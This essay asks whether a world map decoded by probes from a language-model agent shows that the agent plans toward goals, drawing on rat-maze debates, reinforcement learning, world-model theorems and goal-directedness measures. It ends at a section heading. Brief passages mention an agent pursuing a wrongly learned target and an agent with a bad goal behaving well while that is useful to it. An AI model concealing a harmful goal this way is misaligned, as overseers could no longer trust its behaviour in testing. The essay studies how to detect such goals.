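# Does a world map decoded from an AI agent show that it plans toward goals?

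## Maps, habits, planning and probes: the terms of the question

A language-model agent is a large language model that repeatedly receives a description of its situation, chooses an action and receives the result. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes such agents from static language models by their long sequences of actions with feedback from the world. As the model processes a description, it computes intermediate numbers called activations, which researchers with access to the model can record. They can then train a probe, a much smaller classifier, to predict some property of the situation from the activations alone. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* with a model that moved through a grid of squares towards a goal, and their probe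 recovered the approximate positions of the agent and the goal.

Planning means working out, before acting, which action leads to a goal, by following a model of what each action brings about. Being able to decode an agent's position doesn't show that it plans, since an agent that runs purely on habit also has to register where it is. Psychologists argued over the same inference about rats in the 1930s and 1940s, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

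### Tolman's maps and Hull's habits

Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, recount a dispute over why rats that ran the same maze repeatedly made fewer errors and took less time. One camp credited stimulus-response habits, which are actions that a situation triggers because they were rewarded there before, whatever the outcome is worth now. Edward Thorndike had supplied the learning rule that reward strengthens the link between a stimulus and the response that preceded the reward. Clark Hull of Yale built this rule into a general theory, and in 1943 he described the brain as an "automatic switchboard" that routes impulses from the senses to the muscles (quoted in Delmore, 2024, *Re-Charting Tolman’s Cognitive Maps*). Edward Tolman of Berkeley thought this mechanism was too simple. He argued that the rat forms something like a map of the maze, with its routes and the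 relations between places, and that this map determines which response the rat makes.

A cognitive map, in the sense that matters for planning, is an internal representation of how places or states are connected that an agent could use for goals other than the one it was pursuing when it learned the map. Tolman may have meant less. Delmore argues that Tolman's "map" was a metaphor for causal relations that psychologists could chart, and that the literal reading, a map-like thing in the head, took hold only in the 1970s.

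Hull allowed more inner machinery than the switchboard suggests. In *Knowledge and Purpose as Habit Mechanisms* (1930), he described how habits alone could build a copy of the outside world. An animal responds to each event in a fixed series, and each response produces sensations in the animal's own body. When the series repeats, the sensation from each response becomes attached to the next response. After that, the first event alone can set off the whole chain. The animal then carries what Hull called "a kind of replica" of that stretch of the world. The chain may even run faster than the events themselves, and this is how Hull explained foresight, as when an animal flees before harm comes.

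So Hull could have kept his habit theory even if someone in 1940 had read a copy of the maze out of a rat's brain. But the replica in his theory replays a single sequence with no branches, and an animal needs branches to choose between two routes by their consequences.

### From the quarrel to a definition, and to algorithms

Later psychologists turned the dispute into a test. Under Dolan and Dayan's two criteria, an action is goal-directed if it depends on knowledge of the link between the action and its outcome, and on the outcome's current value. For example, a rat that presses a lever for cheese in a goal-directed way will press less if it starts getting the cheese whether or not it presses, or if cheese has since made it ill. *Hierarchical Action Control* uses the same criteria and warns that showing that an action is a habit is not straightforward, since an animal may carry on as before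 only because it has not noticed the change.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies trial-and-error decisions, gives both kinds of control a computational form. Its basic terms are states (for instance, squares in a maze), actions, transitions from one state to another, and rewards. A policy, as Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology*, define it, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Where chance plays no part and the agent chooses well from then on, the values obey a simple recursion:

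Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the state the action leads to, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there.

A model-free controller stores only the policy or the values. It learns from prediction errors. After each move, it compares the stored value of the previous state with the reward it received plus the stored value of the new state, and corrects the previous state's value accordingly. A model-based controller stores the transitions and rewards, and computes values when it has to choose by searching through possible sequences of actions. Drummond and Niv (2024) describe the trade-off in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*. Stored values take little computation to use but are slow to learn and correct, while search adapts at once but needs much more computation as the sequences lengthen. Dolan and Dayan treat the two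 as ends of a spectrum. The successor representation lies between them, and is a stored table of how often the agent will visit each state from each other state under its current behaviour.

Neuroscientists commonly match model-based control to goal-directed action and model-free control to habit. Daw cautions in *Model-based reinforcement learning as cognitive search* that when a rat takes a new route through a maze, the experimenter observes only the route, and the map is a theory to explain it. The same caution applies equally to machines.

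### Three controllers on nine squares

Grids of squares are a standard test bed for reinforcement learning, and a 3 by 3 grid is enough to show the distinction. Each square is labeled by column and row, counting from the bottom left. The agent starts at (1,1) and can move left, right, up or down. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal at (3,3), the top right corner. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

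Controller A is a table that maps each position to an action. Controller B stores a value for every move and takes the move with the highest value, preferring right to up when they tie. Controller C stores where every move leads and the coordinates of the goal. Before it moves, it lists the squares it can reach in one step, then in two, and so on until it reaches the goal. It then follows the path it found. Like B, it tries right before up. After training, the entries for the squares along the route look like this.

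| Square | A: action | B: values of moves | C: where moves lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | right | right 0.73, up 0.73 | right to (2,1), up to (1,2) |
| (2,1) | right | left 0.66, right 0.81, up 0.81 | left to (1,1), right to (3,1), up to (2,2) |
| (3,1) | up | left 0.73, up 0.90 | left to (2,1), up to (3,2) |
| (3,2) | up | left 0.81, down 0.81, up 1.00 | left to (2,2), down to (3,1), up to (3,3) |

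B's numbers come from the recursion, which gives 1 for the last move, 0.9 × 1 for the move before it, 0.9 × 0.9 for the one before that, and so on back to the start.

Controllers A, B and C all go right, right, up, up, so an observer cannot tell them apart by watching. Adding a probe for position does not help, because each controller must register its current square to find the correct row. A probe trained on any controller's internal state will therefore recover its position.

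If the goal moves to the top left corner, (1,3), and each controller is given the new coordinates, A and B still walk to the old corner, which is now empty. A cannot store the coordinates. B's value of 0.73 for "right" at the start summarizes past reward without recording how much came from each square, so B cannot use the new coordinates to correct it. Drummond and Niv make this point with a commuter who hears that the road home is blocked. A model-free learner has to reach the block to learn from it. When B reaches the empty corner and finds no reward, the value of its last move drops. If B updates one step at a time, the values of earlier moves stay the same on that trip and are corrected over later trips, starting with the moves closest to the corner. C overwrites one entry, searches the same table of transitions, and moves up twice, without retraining.

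An agent can reroute to a new goal without searching, which matters for language models. Suppose A gets a larger table, with one row for each pair of current square and goal square, 72 rows in all. If its training covered every row, A will walk to the new goal immediately. A probe will then recover both A's position and the goal's position, just as in the language-model case. The larger table fails only on changes its training left out, such as a new wall. Rerouting is evidence of search to the extent that the change is new to the agent, and it is hard to know what is new to a model trained on a vast body of text.

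### What a probe adds

The simplest probe multiplies the activations h by a matrix of weights W, adds a constant b, and turns the result into a prediction of some property. The researcher adjusts W and b on examples with known answers, then tests the probe on new ones. A nonlinear probe adds a layer or two in between, so it can pick up more complicated patterns. If the probe predicts the property well, the property is decodable, meaning an outside observer can recover it from the activations, whether or not the system uses it.

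In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list ways a probe's good score can mislead. The probe may have detected something that only correlates with the property. Later stages of the network may never use the information, which can be left over from earlier processing. A powerful enough probe may also be computing the property itself.

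The nine squares illustrate that last possibility. As long as the grid stays fixed, position determines every fact about the surroundings, including the distance to the goal, whether there is an edge to the right, and which squares are adjacent. A flexible probe that gets the position from controller A could learn to output the entire floor plan, even though A stores no connection between any two squares. Barez and colleagues distinguish between a property that can be computed from a representation and one that the representation encodes. One check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and see how far its accuracy falls. A large drop suggests that the probe is reading information present in the representation, but doesn't show whether the model uses it. The survey accordingly classes establishing that information is present and suggesting hypotheses as proper uses of probes,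 and claiming that "the model uses" the information as an improper one.

Arghal and colleagues use "cognitive map" for the decoded layout, in which the probe labels each square as agent, goal, wall or open. This usage is looser than the definition above, which requires connections that could serve other goals.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

"The agent has a map and plans with it" bundles at least four claims:

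- An observer can decode the map from the agent's internal states.
- The map affects what the agent does.
- The agent searches the map to compare the consequences of different actions.
- The search serves a goal that the agent holds.

The small grid shows why evidence for one shouldn't be taken as evidence for the next, though it often is. To find out whether an internal state affects behaviour, researchers change it and watch what happens. They may damage part of an animal's brain, or copy activations from one run of a network into another, which is called patching. If controller A's internal record of (1,1) is replaced with that of (3,1), A goes up instead of right. A's representation of position can be decoded and drives its action, but A does not plan. Evidence of search must also show that the agent's choice depends on what its stored connections imply about actions it has not yet taken.

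An agent can also search without having a goal of its own. A language model asked for a story in which a thief escapes from a building might work through the floor plan to find the exit, but the exit would be the thief's goal rather than the model's. Controller C is also an awkward case, since anyone can change its goal by overwriting one entry. To attribute a goal to the agent itself, one would want the same outcome to keep guiding its choices as tasks and instructions vary, and those choices to change when the outcome loses its value.

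### Why it matters whose goal it is

If an agent behaves as though it had a certain goal, observers can make reasonable guesses about what it will do in new situations, including those where thorough safety testing is impractical, as *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) points out. Attributing the wrong goal leads to wrong guesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Anyone who thought the agent wanted the coin would have expected it to go to the new location. Its behaviour is consistent with planning toward a wrongly learned target, but also with learned action tendencies that have no target at all. These explanations would lead to different predictions if, say, someone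 blocked the usual way to the old spot.

Definitions of misalignment also depend on the issue. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) distinguishes writers who locate misalignment in an agent's goals from those who locate it in behaviour. Joe Carlsmith is in the second group, but he means unintended behaviour that stems from problems with the system's objectives, so his definition also relies on a view about objectives. Experts disagree about such views. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gathered the judgements of 272 specialists, one respondent traced the harm to human values imprinted on the model and denied that AI has goals of its own. Another chose to count any harmful action outside human intention as the pursuit of a goal, however the goal came about.

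Arghal and colleagues give two reasons why watching behaviour alone will not resolve this. An agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the skill, and an agent with a bad goal may behave well while doing so is useful to it.

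## What follows from having a map: arguments and theorems

In 1935 Edwin Guthrie, a stimulus-response psychologist, raised an objection to Tolman that applies just as well to a map decoded from a machine. He argued that Tolman attributed realizations, judgements and hypotheses to the rat but didn't explain why any of these makes it move. In his words, "the rat is left buried in thought". *Images and Plans* (Miller, Galanter and Pribram, 1960) quotes the passage in full. New World Encyclopedia's *Edward C. Tolman* mistakenly credits the objection to Hull.

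Miller, Galanter and Pribram favoured Tolman's side of the dispute, but thought that nobody had answered Guthrie adequately. They argued that a hungry rat whose map includes the food still has to get from knowing the layout to acting on it. Cognitive theorists skipped this step because they inferred the map from the rat's behaviour, so it seemed obvious to them that the rat would go to the food and eat. Miller, Galanter and Pribram recall Karl Lashley making a similar complaint to Wolfgang Köhler, who assumed that an ape that grasps the layout of a problem will act appropriately. Lashley compared Köhler's position to a magnificent bridge in Alaska that led to impenetrable underbrush.

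Controller C from the nine-square grid has a complete map in its table of moves, but it also stores a goal square and follows a rule to find a path to that square and take it. If someone replaced this rule with one that keeps C as far from the goal square as possible, C would stay near the bottom left corner, even though its map would be the same. A researcher who decoded only the table could not predict whether C would go to the goal square or avoid it.

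### Tolman's reply

Tolman did have a principle that led from knowledge to action, and Guthrie quoted it in a 1937 article. Under this principle, an animal that has acquired an expectation and has the right motivation tends to treat a nearby object in whatever way lets it reach or avoid a more distant one. Guthrie objected that this added a step, since associations between stimulus and response predict the behaviour directly, but he did not call it incorrect.

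Tolman also included an action in the expectation. In an autobiographical sketch reprinted in Ritchie's *Edward Chace Tolman* (1964), he explains that the animal expects a given response to a given sign to lead to a further object or goal. He complained that readers had mistaken this for a mere association between two stimuli. An expectation resembles one row of C's table for the grid, which records the square that a given move leads to from a given square. Tolman later spoke of a "belief-value matrix", in which each unit joins a belief to a value.

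This is a good answer to Guthrie, but it adds to the map a goal, which comes from motivation, and a rule for pursuing that goal, which comes from the principle. Some of Tolman's contemporaries doubted that he had specified either well enough. Delmore reports that Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl suspected him in 1954 of using metaphors like the map to cover "some very serious axiomatic gaps". In 1959 Tolman was still filling in the steps between knowledge and behaviour, using "valences" and "performance vectors" that he described as a tentative logic of his own.

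Tolman's *A Reply to Professor Guthrie*, his direct response to the 1937 article, helps less. He accepted many of the criticisms and countered with latent learning, in which rats learn a maze without making the correct turns appreciably more often during the learning period. Latent learning is evidence of knowledge without a matching habit, but it doesn't explain how knowledge leads to action.

### From competence to a model

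Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem in the opposite direction, from successful action to a map. *General agents contain world models* shows that if an agent does well enough at a wide enough range of goals, an observer can work out from its choices how its environment behaves. AI researchers had long disagreed about whether capable agents need such knowledge. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour is possible without internal representations.

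The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. Action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, and the agent can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. The agent fully observes the state. Its policy takes the history so far and a goal, and returns an action.

A simple goal is to reach one of a set of states, or take one of a set of actions, now, at the next step, or eventually. Simple goals can be combined into sequences, and the number of sub-goals in a sequence is its depth. A goal can also include alternatives. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine, through a series of actions that must all succeed, or find an engineer and raise the alarm. If the repair is difficult, the robot does better to look for the engineer.

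The agent does not have to be perfect. For every goal of depth up to n, it must satisfy a regret bound:

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(best possible policy achieves the goal)

With δ = 0.1, for instance, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible policy. The theorem does not depend on how engineers built or trained the agent.

In the proof, the agent in effect places bets. Suppose the floor of the nine-square grid is slippery, so that moving right from (1,1) works with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. An observer who doesn't know this number sets a goal with two alternatives. Both require the agent to try moving right from (1,1) ten times, returning there as needed. One requires it to reach (2,1) on at most r of those tries, and the other requires more than r. The agent has to commit to one, and its choice of action reveals which.

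"More than seven" is the better bet when r is 7, with a 68% chance against 32%, but "at most eight" is better when r is 8, with 62% against 38%. As the observer raises r from zero, a perfect agent therefore switches to the "at most" bet when r reaches 8. The observer can conclude that the unknown probability lies between about 0.74 and 0.84. Using a hundred tries instead of ten would make that range about 0.01 wide. An imperfect agent may switch early or late when the bets are close, which makes the estimate less precise. The observer recovers the whole transition model by repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome.

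Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error bound is 0.25 at depth 10, 0.075 at depth 100 and 0.024 at depth 1,000. Greater depth can make up for a poor success rate. An agent that achieves goals of depth 1,000 only a tenth as often as the best policy still reveals the same probability to within 0.071. But for a rare transition with P = 0.001, the bound at depth 100 with δ = 0.1 is nearly five times P, so the agent may never have learned that the transition can happen.

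The assumptions are somewhat stronger than necessary. The proof uses only a small set of goals rather than all of them, and average competence may be enough in practice. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, violating the regret bound, but the average error of the recovered model still shrank in proportion to 1/√n.

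The result depends on the depth of the agent's goals, though. An agent that is optimal only for goals at the next step has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer cannot recover any transition probabilities from such an agent's policy. The main theorem also gives no useful bound for the single goal "eventually reach that square", which has depth one. Arghal and colleagues gave their language-model agent a goal of this kind, so the theorem doesn't establish what that agent must have learned.

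An agent needs to know more to adapt to new environments than to pursue new goals. Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Suppose one feature of the environment influences another at the same moment. An agent that knows the joint probabilities of the two can plan for any goal without knowing which influences which. But if someone takes control of one feature, the agent needs to know the direction of influence to predict the other.

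### What the theorem leaves open

The recovered model is a property of the policy, which is what the agent would do for every goal and history. The agent doesn't have to store the model as a separate structure or search it. An engineer could work out in advance the best move for every square, every goal up to some depth and every stage of progress towards it, and store the results in an enormous version of controller A. This controller would satisfy the regret bound, and the observer could use the bets to recover the transition probabilities from it, but it would still only look up a row. Richens and colleagues write that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

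They also conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. This is true if "model-free" means without acquiring the information in a model, but a general agent's control could still be model-free in the sense used for animals.

One could reply that no real network has room for such a table, but a compact controller doesn't have to search either. Even on nine squares there are more than a billion ten-square itineraries, while C needs only two dozen entries for the moves. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, treats this kind of economy as a mark of understanding. He uses Daniel Dennett's test, which counts a pattern in data as real if some description of it is shorter than a full listing and predicts much better than chance. On this account, a system that only memorizes its training data does not understand what it models. Yet the 72-row version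 of controller A, which accepts any goal square, can complete all the ten-square itineraries on the ordinary grid without searching, by heading for the next square on the list.

The theorem does not show that an agent with a model is competent or has a goal. An agent may have an accurate model but plan badly with it, so it can miss the regret bound and the bets may fail to reveal its model. A system with a model may also have no goal. For example, an engineer could attach C's table of moves to a program that answers questions such as "Where does up lead from (2,1)?" The program has a map that could be used for any goal, but it pursues none, and nothing it does depends on the value of an outcome.

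Real networks come close to this case. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, discuss one that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. A single neuron in it tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, so it was a small model of the writer's state of mind. Fixing the neuron at one made the network produce positive text, and fixing it at zero made it produce negative text. The representation could be decoded and it affected the output, but neither finding is a reason to think the network wanted good reviews.

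Language-model agents are harder to classify because the same network may both choose actions and predict their consequences. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, observes that training on next-word prediction can teach a model to do either, or to infer an action from its result, depending on the training text. Such a network might use a decoded map only to predict what happens next.

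### What counts as a world model

"World model" has no settled meaning. Zhu lists uses that range from video generators and learned simulators to systems that predict observations and actions together. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities. Li and colleagues propose a definition based on states rather than transitions, intended for researchers who look inside networks.

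Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world w is the actual living room, and a camera turns it into an input α(w). The first part of the network, f₁, turns the input into activations, from which the rest of the network computes commands for the motors. The network contains a world model if a simple function g, such as a linear probe, gets the same description from the activations as a simple function φ gets from the world itself:

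g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

Here the description might be the robot's position on a floor plan. Both functions have to be simple, since a complicated g could do all the work by itself. Up to this point, the definition asks only for decodability. Li and colleagues then add conditions to exclude trivial cases:

- The model is *learned* if no comparably simple function could get the same description straight from the input.
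- It is *emergent* if no comparably simple function could get it from the output, which would suggest that the task had forced the network to represent it.
- It is *causal* if its state determines some varying aspect of the output, so that changing the state changes that aspect predictably.

The condition on learning can exclude information that a probe decodes successfully. For instance, researchers have found linear representations of geography inside language models. But counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of such facts, so Li and colleagues want more work before they call the geography learned. Similarly, if an agent's prompt states its coordinates, recovering them from its activations doesn't show much.

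Li and colleagues would disagree with Richens and colleagues about whether an enormous lookup table can contain a world model. Li and colleagues point out that a tic-tac-toe program could predict every next board perfectly from a list of move sequences, and they see no use in calling that a model of the game. Under Richens and colleagues' approach, a table can encode a model as long as an observer can recover the transition probabilities from its choices. Richens and colleagues also object to supervised probes, because it can be unclear whether the model is in the agent, the probe, or the two together. The dispute is partly about the word "model", but it matters for planning because, as the lookup table shows, an agent's choices can contain complete information about the environment without any process that uses it to compare actions.

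An agent can meet all of Li and colleagues' conditions without having a cognitive map. Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to future work, and an agent that runs on habit can meet every condition. Suppose controller A, which stores no connection between any two squares, receives a camera image instead of its coordinates and has to compute its square before it looks up the move. Its record of the square is then learned, provided that no simple function of the pixels gives the same answer. The record is emergent because four possible moves cannot identify nine squares, and it is causal because changing it changes the move.

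### What a goal would add

None of these definitions includes a goal. Under Dennett's intentional stance, a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it is the best way to predict its behavior. Under the rival, representational view, a goal is an internal state that stands for an outcome and combines with knowledge of what actions lead to, so that a different state would produce a different action. Controller C's stored coordinates are such a state, while Controller A has none, no matter how well "it wants to reach the corner" predicts its route.

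Tolman's early behaviourism was close to the intentional stance. He took from the philosopher Ralph Perry the idea that behaviour is purposive if it is persistent and "docile", meaning teachable. The cat in Thorndike's puzzle box, for example, keeps trying to get out and gets better at it. Ritchie explains that Tolman used "purpose" and "cognition" as names for ways of behaving, not for kinds of internal events. MacCorquodale and Meehl later distinguished "intervening variables", which a theorist defines wholly by their relations to stimuli and behaviour, from "hypothetical constructs", which have properties of their own inside the animal. Tolman replied that every theory assumes some such properties. He called his theory a "pseudo-brain model" and admitted that it was far more "pseudo" than "brain".

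The two views of goals often agree in practice. When the goal moves, the prediction based on controller A's supposed goal fails, so a believer in the intentional stance would drop or revise the attribution, as would a representationalist. They disagree about the enormous lookup table. If the table behaves exactly like a controller that searches, whatever goal it is given, then on the intentional stance the table and the controller have the same goals. A representationalist would still want to know whether anything inside the table stands for the outcome and combines with knowledge of the moves.

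### Behavioural measures and their limits

Researchers who measure goal-directedness from behaviour have to separate it from ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, criticise earlier measures, including one by MacDermott and colleagues, for equating it with success at the task. They define it instead as the propensity to use one's resources and capabilities for a given goal. This is looser than goal-directed action in the psychologists' sense, as it does not require the action to depend on the outcome's current value. Their score is

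(actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full capability − random performance)

so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means full use of the model's abilities.

In one task used by Everitt and colleagues, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements that it can repeat without limit. They first test how accurately the model estimates the height of a block when that is its only task. They then simulate the towers it would build if it chose blocks with that accuracy. If random pairs average 15 cm, the simulated towers 16.2 cm and the model's actual towers 15.6 cm, the actual towers beat random pairs by 0.6 cm and the simulated ones beat them by 1.2 cm. The score is the first gain divided by the second, or 0.5.

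Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. They often took too few measurements, and prompts urging them to try harder helped only somewhat. The models could estimate heights better than they did during the larger task, which success rates alone would not show. There is still some doubt about the cause, because combining several skills may be a skill in itself.

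The score can't distinguish planning from habit, because controllers A, B and C would all score 1 on the original grid. Another of Everitt and colleagues' measures, the number of times a model chooses to measure a block, has the same problem. A high count may reflect persistence, but language models can also get stuck repeating the same output. Both measures also take the goal as given, because the researchers state it in the prompt.

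Finding out which goal an agent has is harder. Richens and colleagues describe three related problems. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, their own method derives the model from the policy and the goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from the policy and the model. Even with a perfect model of the environment, an observer can fully determine the agent's rewards only by seeing its optimal policy in several environments. Behaviour in one environment always fits more than one goal. For instance, any behaviour is optimal for an agent that is indifferent to every outcome. Richens and colleagues add that an observer may even be able to fit a particular set of beliefs and preferences to an agent that acts at random.

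An observer who sees only an agent's behaviour must guess both its goal and its model of the world. If the agent walks up the left side of the grid and stops at (1,3), that square may be its goal, or its goal may be (3,3) and its map may wrongly include a wall in the way. A decoded map could help decide between these explanations, because the second requires the wall to be on the map. But it can do so only if the agent uses the decoded map to choose its actions.

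## Tests that change the maze

When a rat always runs from the same start to the same food box, we can't tell from its route whether it is following a map or a chain of habits. Controllers A, B and C posed the same problem on the nine squares. To separate the two explanations, psychologists from the late 1920s trained rats in a maze and then changed it. They put food in a maze that had held none, blocked the path the rats had learned, or started them from the opposite side. They expected a rat with a map to adjust at once and a rat with habits to need retraining. The method's weakness is that an animal or a machine can also adjust at once without planning.

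### Food that arrives late

In 1929 Hugh Blodgett ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with six choice points. One group found food at the end every day, a second found none until the seventh day, and a third found none until the third day. The rats in the second and third groups kept entering dead ends until they found food, and then their errors fell steeply. Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with 14 choice points over 17 days. Rats that first found food on day 11 made about as few errors on day 12 as rats that had found it every day.

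Tolman cited this effect, called latent learning, in his reply to Guthrie. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the rats are neither hungry nor thirsty at first and ignore the food and water they pass. When they are put back in the maze hungry or thirsty, they rush to the right spot.

These results are hard to explain with a theory in which reward reinforces each turn, because there was no food to act as a reward. Controller B doesn't easily explain them either, since it would correct the earlier turns only over later runs.

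But the rats need not have searched a map, because the successor representation's stored table of expected visits is enough. Suppose an agent wanders the nine squares at random, with no reward anywhere. For each square, it learns how many visits to (3,3) to expect from there, counting a visit k moves ahead as 0.9 to the power k. The entries are 0.53 for the start, 0.58 for the two squares next to it, 0.71 for the three squares two moves from the start, 0.99 for the two squares beside the goal corner and 1.90 for the corner. When the agent finds a reward of 1 in the corner, these entries become the values of the squares. It can then walk straight there by always stepping to the neighbouring square with the highest value, looking only one move ahead.

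Blocking a path is a better test of search than adding food. If a wall closes the passage between (3,2) and (3,3), the agent that uses the table goes right, right and up to (3,2), can't get through, and backs off to a neighbouring square with a value of 0.71. It then returns to (3,2), because its value in the table is still 0.99, and keeps moving back and forth until it has relearned the table. Controller C deletes one transition and goes around through (2,3).

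### The sunburst maze

In 1946, Tolman, Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish ran what became the most famous of the maze experiments. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* (Kim, 2022) reviews it and its successors in detail. The rats crossed a round table, ran down a walled alley on the far side, and followed a path that turned left, right and right again to food. A 5-watt lamp near the food was the only light in the room. After five full training runs, the experimenters closed the alley and added 18 new straight paths radiating from the table, ten degrees apart.

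Of the 53 rats that chose a path, 36% took path 6, which pointed to where the food had been. Only 9.5% took path 9 or 10, the two closest to the old alley. No rat had run path 6 before, so reward could not have strengthened a habit of taking it.

Two later experiments did not replicate the result. Gentry, Brown and Kaplan copied the maze in 1947, and none of their rats took path 6, while 37.5% took path 9 or 10. After nine more training runs, the rats still took no shortcuts. Birch and Korn repeated the test in 1958 and counted every path a rat entered, not only its final choice. More than half of the entries were into the four paths around the old alley. At most 18% were into paths 5 to 7, about what would be expected if the rats had entered paths at random.

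Tolman's team had said that some rats missed the shortcut because they had too little training, so Gentry, Brown and Lee used a maze in which they could measure learning. They trained 80 rats for 11 days on eight choice points, until the rats averaged 0.35 errors per run. When they blocked the route and offered ten new paths, 5% of the rats took the shortcut. More than half took one of the two paths nearest the blocked one, both of which led away from the food.

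Tolman's own rats may have done so well simply because they ran towards the lamp. Tolman's team had argued that rats drawn by the lamp should also have favoured the neighbouring paths 5 and 7, which these rats didn't. Gentry's team thought the lack of preference for those paths also counted against a map. The paths looked alike and lay only ten degrees apart, and paths 5 and 7 led almost to the food, so a rat using a map should often have picked them too. A single sharp peak at path 6 suggests either a remarkable sense of direction or luck.

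In 2018 Wilson and Wilson built the maze in virtual reality and tested 20 people in each condition. With a light at the goal, path 6 was the most popular choice, taken by four people. Under even lighting, one person took path 6 and seven took path 9 or 10. The light explains these people's choices better than it explains the rats'. Gentry's rats kept choosing paths near the old alley when the experimenters moved the light or made it brighter, and in Birch and Korn's experiment the light attracted rats only after 20 extra training runs.

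In 1967, Young and colleagues found another cue in the training route, which had more right turns than left. Rats that couldn't see the room still preferred paths on the food's side, but the preference disappeared when the experimenters evened out the turns.

In 1996 Andrew Bennett argued that no shortcut experiment had ruled out simpler explanations. The animal might already have known the route, kept a running total of its own movements, or recognised a familiar landmark from a new angle and headed for it. Bennett wanted to drop the term "cognitive map", and in the same year Simon Benhamou wanted to drop the assumption that mammals form such maps. Most researchers dropped neither. Kim cites a 2020 study in which bats flew home by straight routes that appear to have been new to them, but even those bats may have used a landmark that nobody noticed. The sunburst maze is poor evidence for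 a map, though textbooks still describe it without mentioning its failed replications.

### The same place or the same turn

The plus maze, which has four arms in a cross, is a less demanding test than a shortcut. It started a decade of argument, which Goodman (2021) reviews in *Place vs. Response Learning*. Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish released rats sometimes from the north arm and sometimes from the south. For one group, the food stayed in the same arm, so the rats had to turn one way from the north and the other way from the south. For the other group, the food moved so that the same turn always led to it. The first group learned much faster, and Tolman's team concluded that rats learn to go to a place more easily than they learn to repeat a turn.

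Blodgett and McCutchan got the opposite result with a different design. They always started the rat in the same arm and put the food in the same arm, so either strategy worked. The only landmark was a reflective disc outside the maze. When they moved the disc to the other side, most rats ignored it and made their usual turn. Moving a single landmark is a poor test of a map, however, because running towards a disc is also a simple habit.

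Later experimenters filled the room with objects and changed the start instead. Suppose a rat has always started in the north and turned right to reach food in the west. If it now starts from the south, it will reach the west arm if it heads for the food's usual place, and the east arm if it repeats the right turn. Most rats head for the place after a little training but repeat the turn after long training. A rat that has to do a second memory task during training may not make this shift.

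In 1948 Tolman distinguished broad maps from narrow "strip-maps" of a single route, and he listed too many repetitions of the same path among the causes of strip-maps. Other conditions also affect whether rats return to a place or repeat a turn. Rats favour the place in a room with plenty to see and the turn in a bare room. Runs 30 seconds apart help them learn the place, while gaps of 15 to 30 minutes help them learn the turn. Stressed rats favour the turn. In water mazes, where rats have to swim, some studies find that they favour the turn first and the place later.

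In 1957, Frank Restle came closest to settling the debate over whether rats are by nature place learners or response learners. He wrote, "A rat in a maze will use all relevant cues," and thought further experiments on the question would be fruitless. Researchers later linked the two strategies to different brain regions by inactivating the hippocampus or the caudate nucleus, but neither is the rat's natural strategy.

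Going to the place is also weaker evidence of planning than it looks. If controller A has the row "at the junction, go west", it will turn right when it comes from the north and left when it comes from the south. The experimenter will score it as a place learner, although it only has a habit stored as a compass direction instead of a body movement. The table below shows what several simple controllers would do after each kind of change.

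| What the agent stores | Start from the opposite side | Food added late | Learned route blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A turn for each junction | Goes to the wrong arm | Improves over several runs | Has to learn again |
| A heading for each place | Goes to the food | Improves over several runs | Has to learn again |
| Expected visits (successor representation) | Goes to the food | Goes to it on the next run | Shuttles at the block until it relearns |
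| The direction of the goal | Goes to the food | Goes to it on the next run | Takes the open path nearest that direction, and may get stuck |
| Where each move leads, searched before moving | Goes to the food | Goes to it on the next run | Reroutes at once |

The sunburst maze blocked a path, but an agent could have solved it with only a sense of the food's direction. An experimenter can distinguish search from a sense of direction only if the block forces the agent to move away from the goal first.

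### A transformer trained on taxi routes

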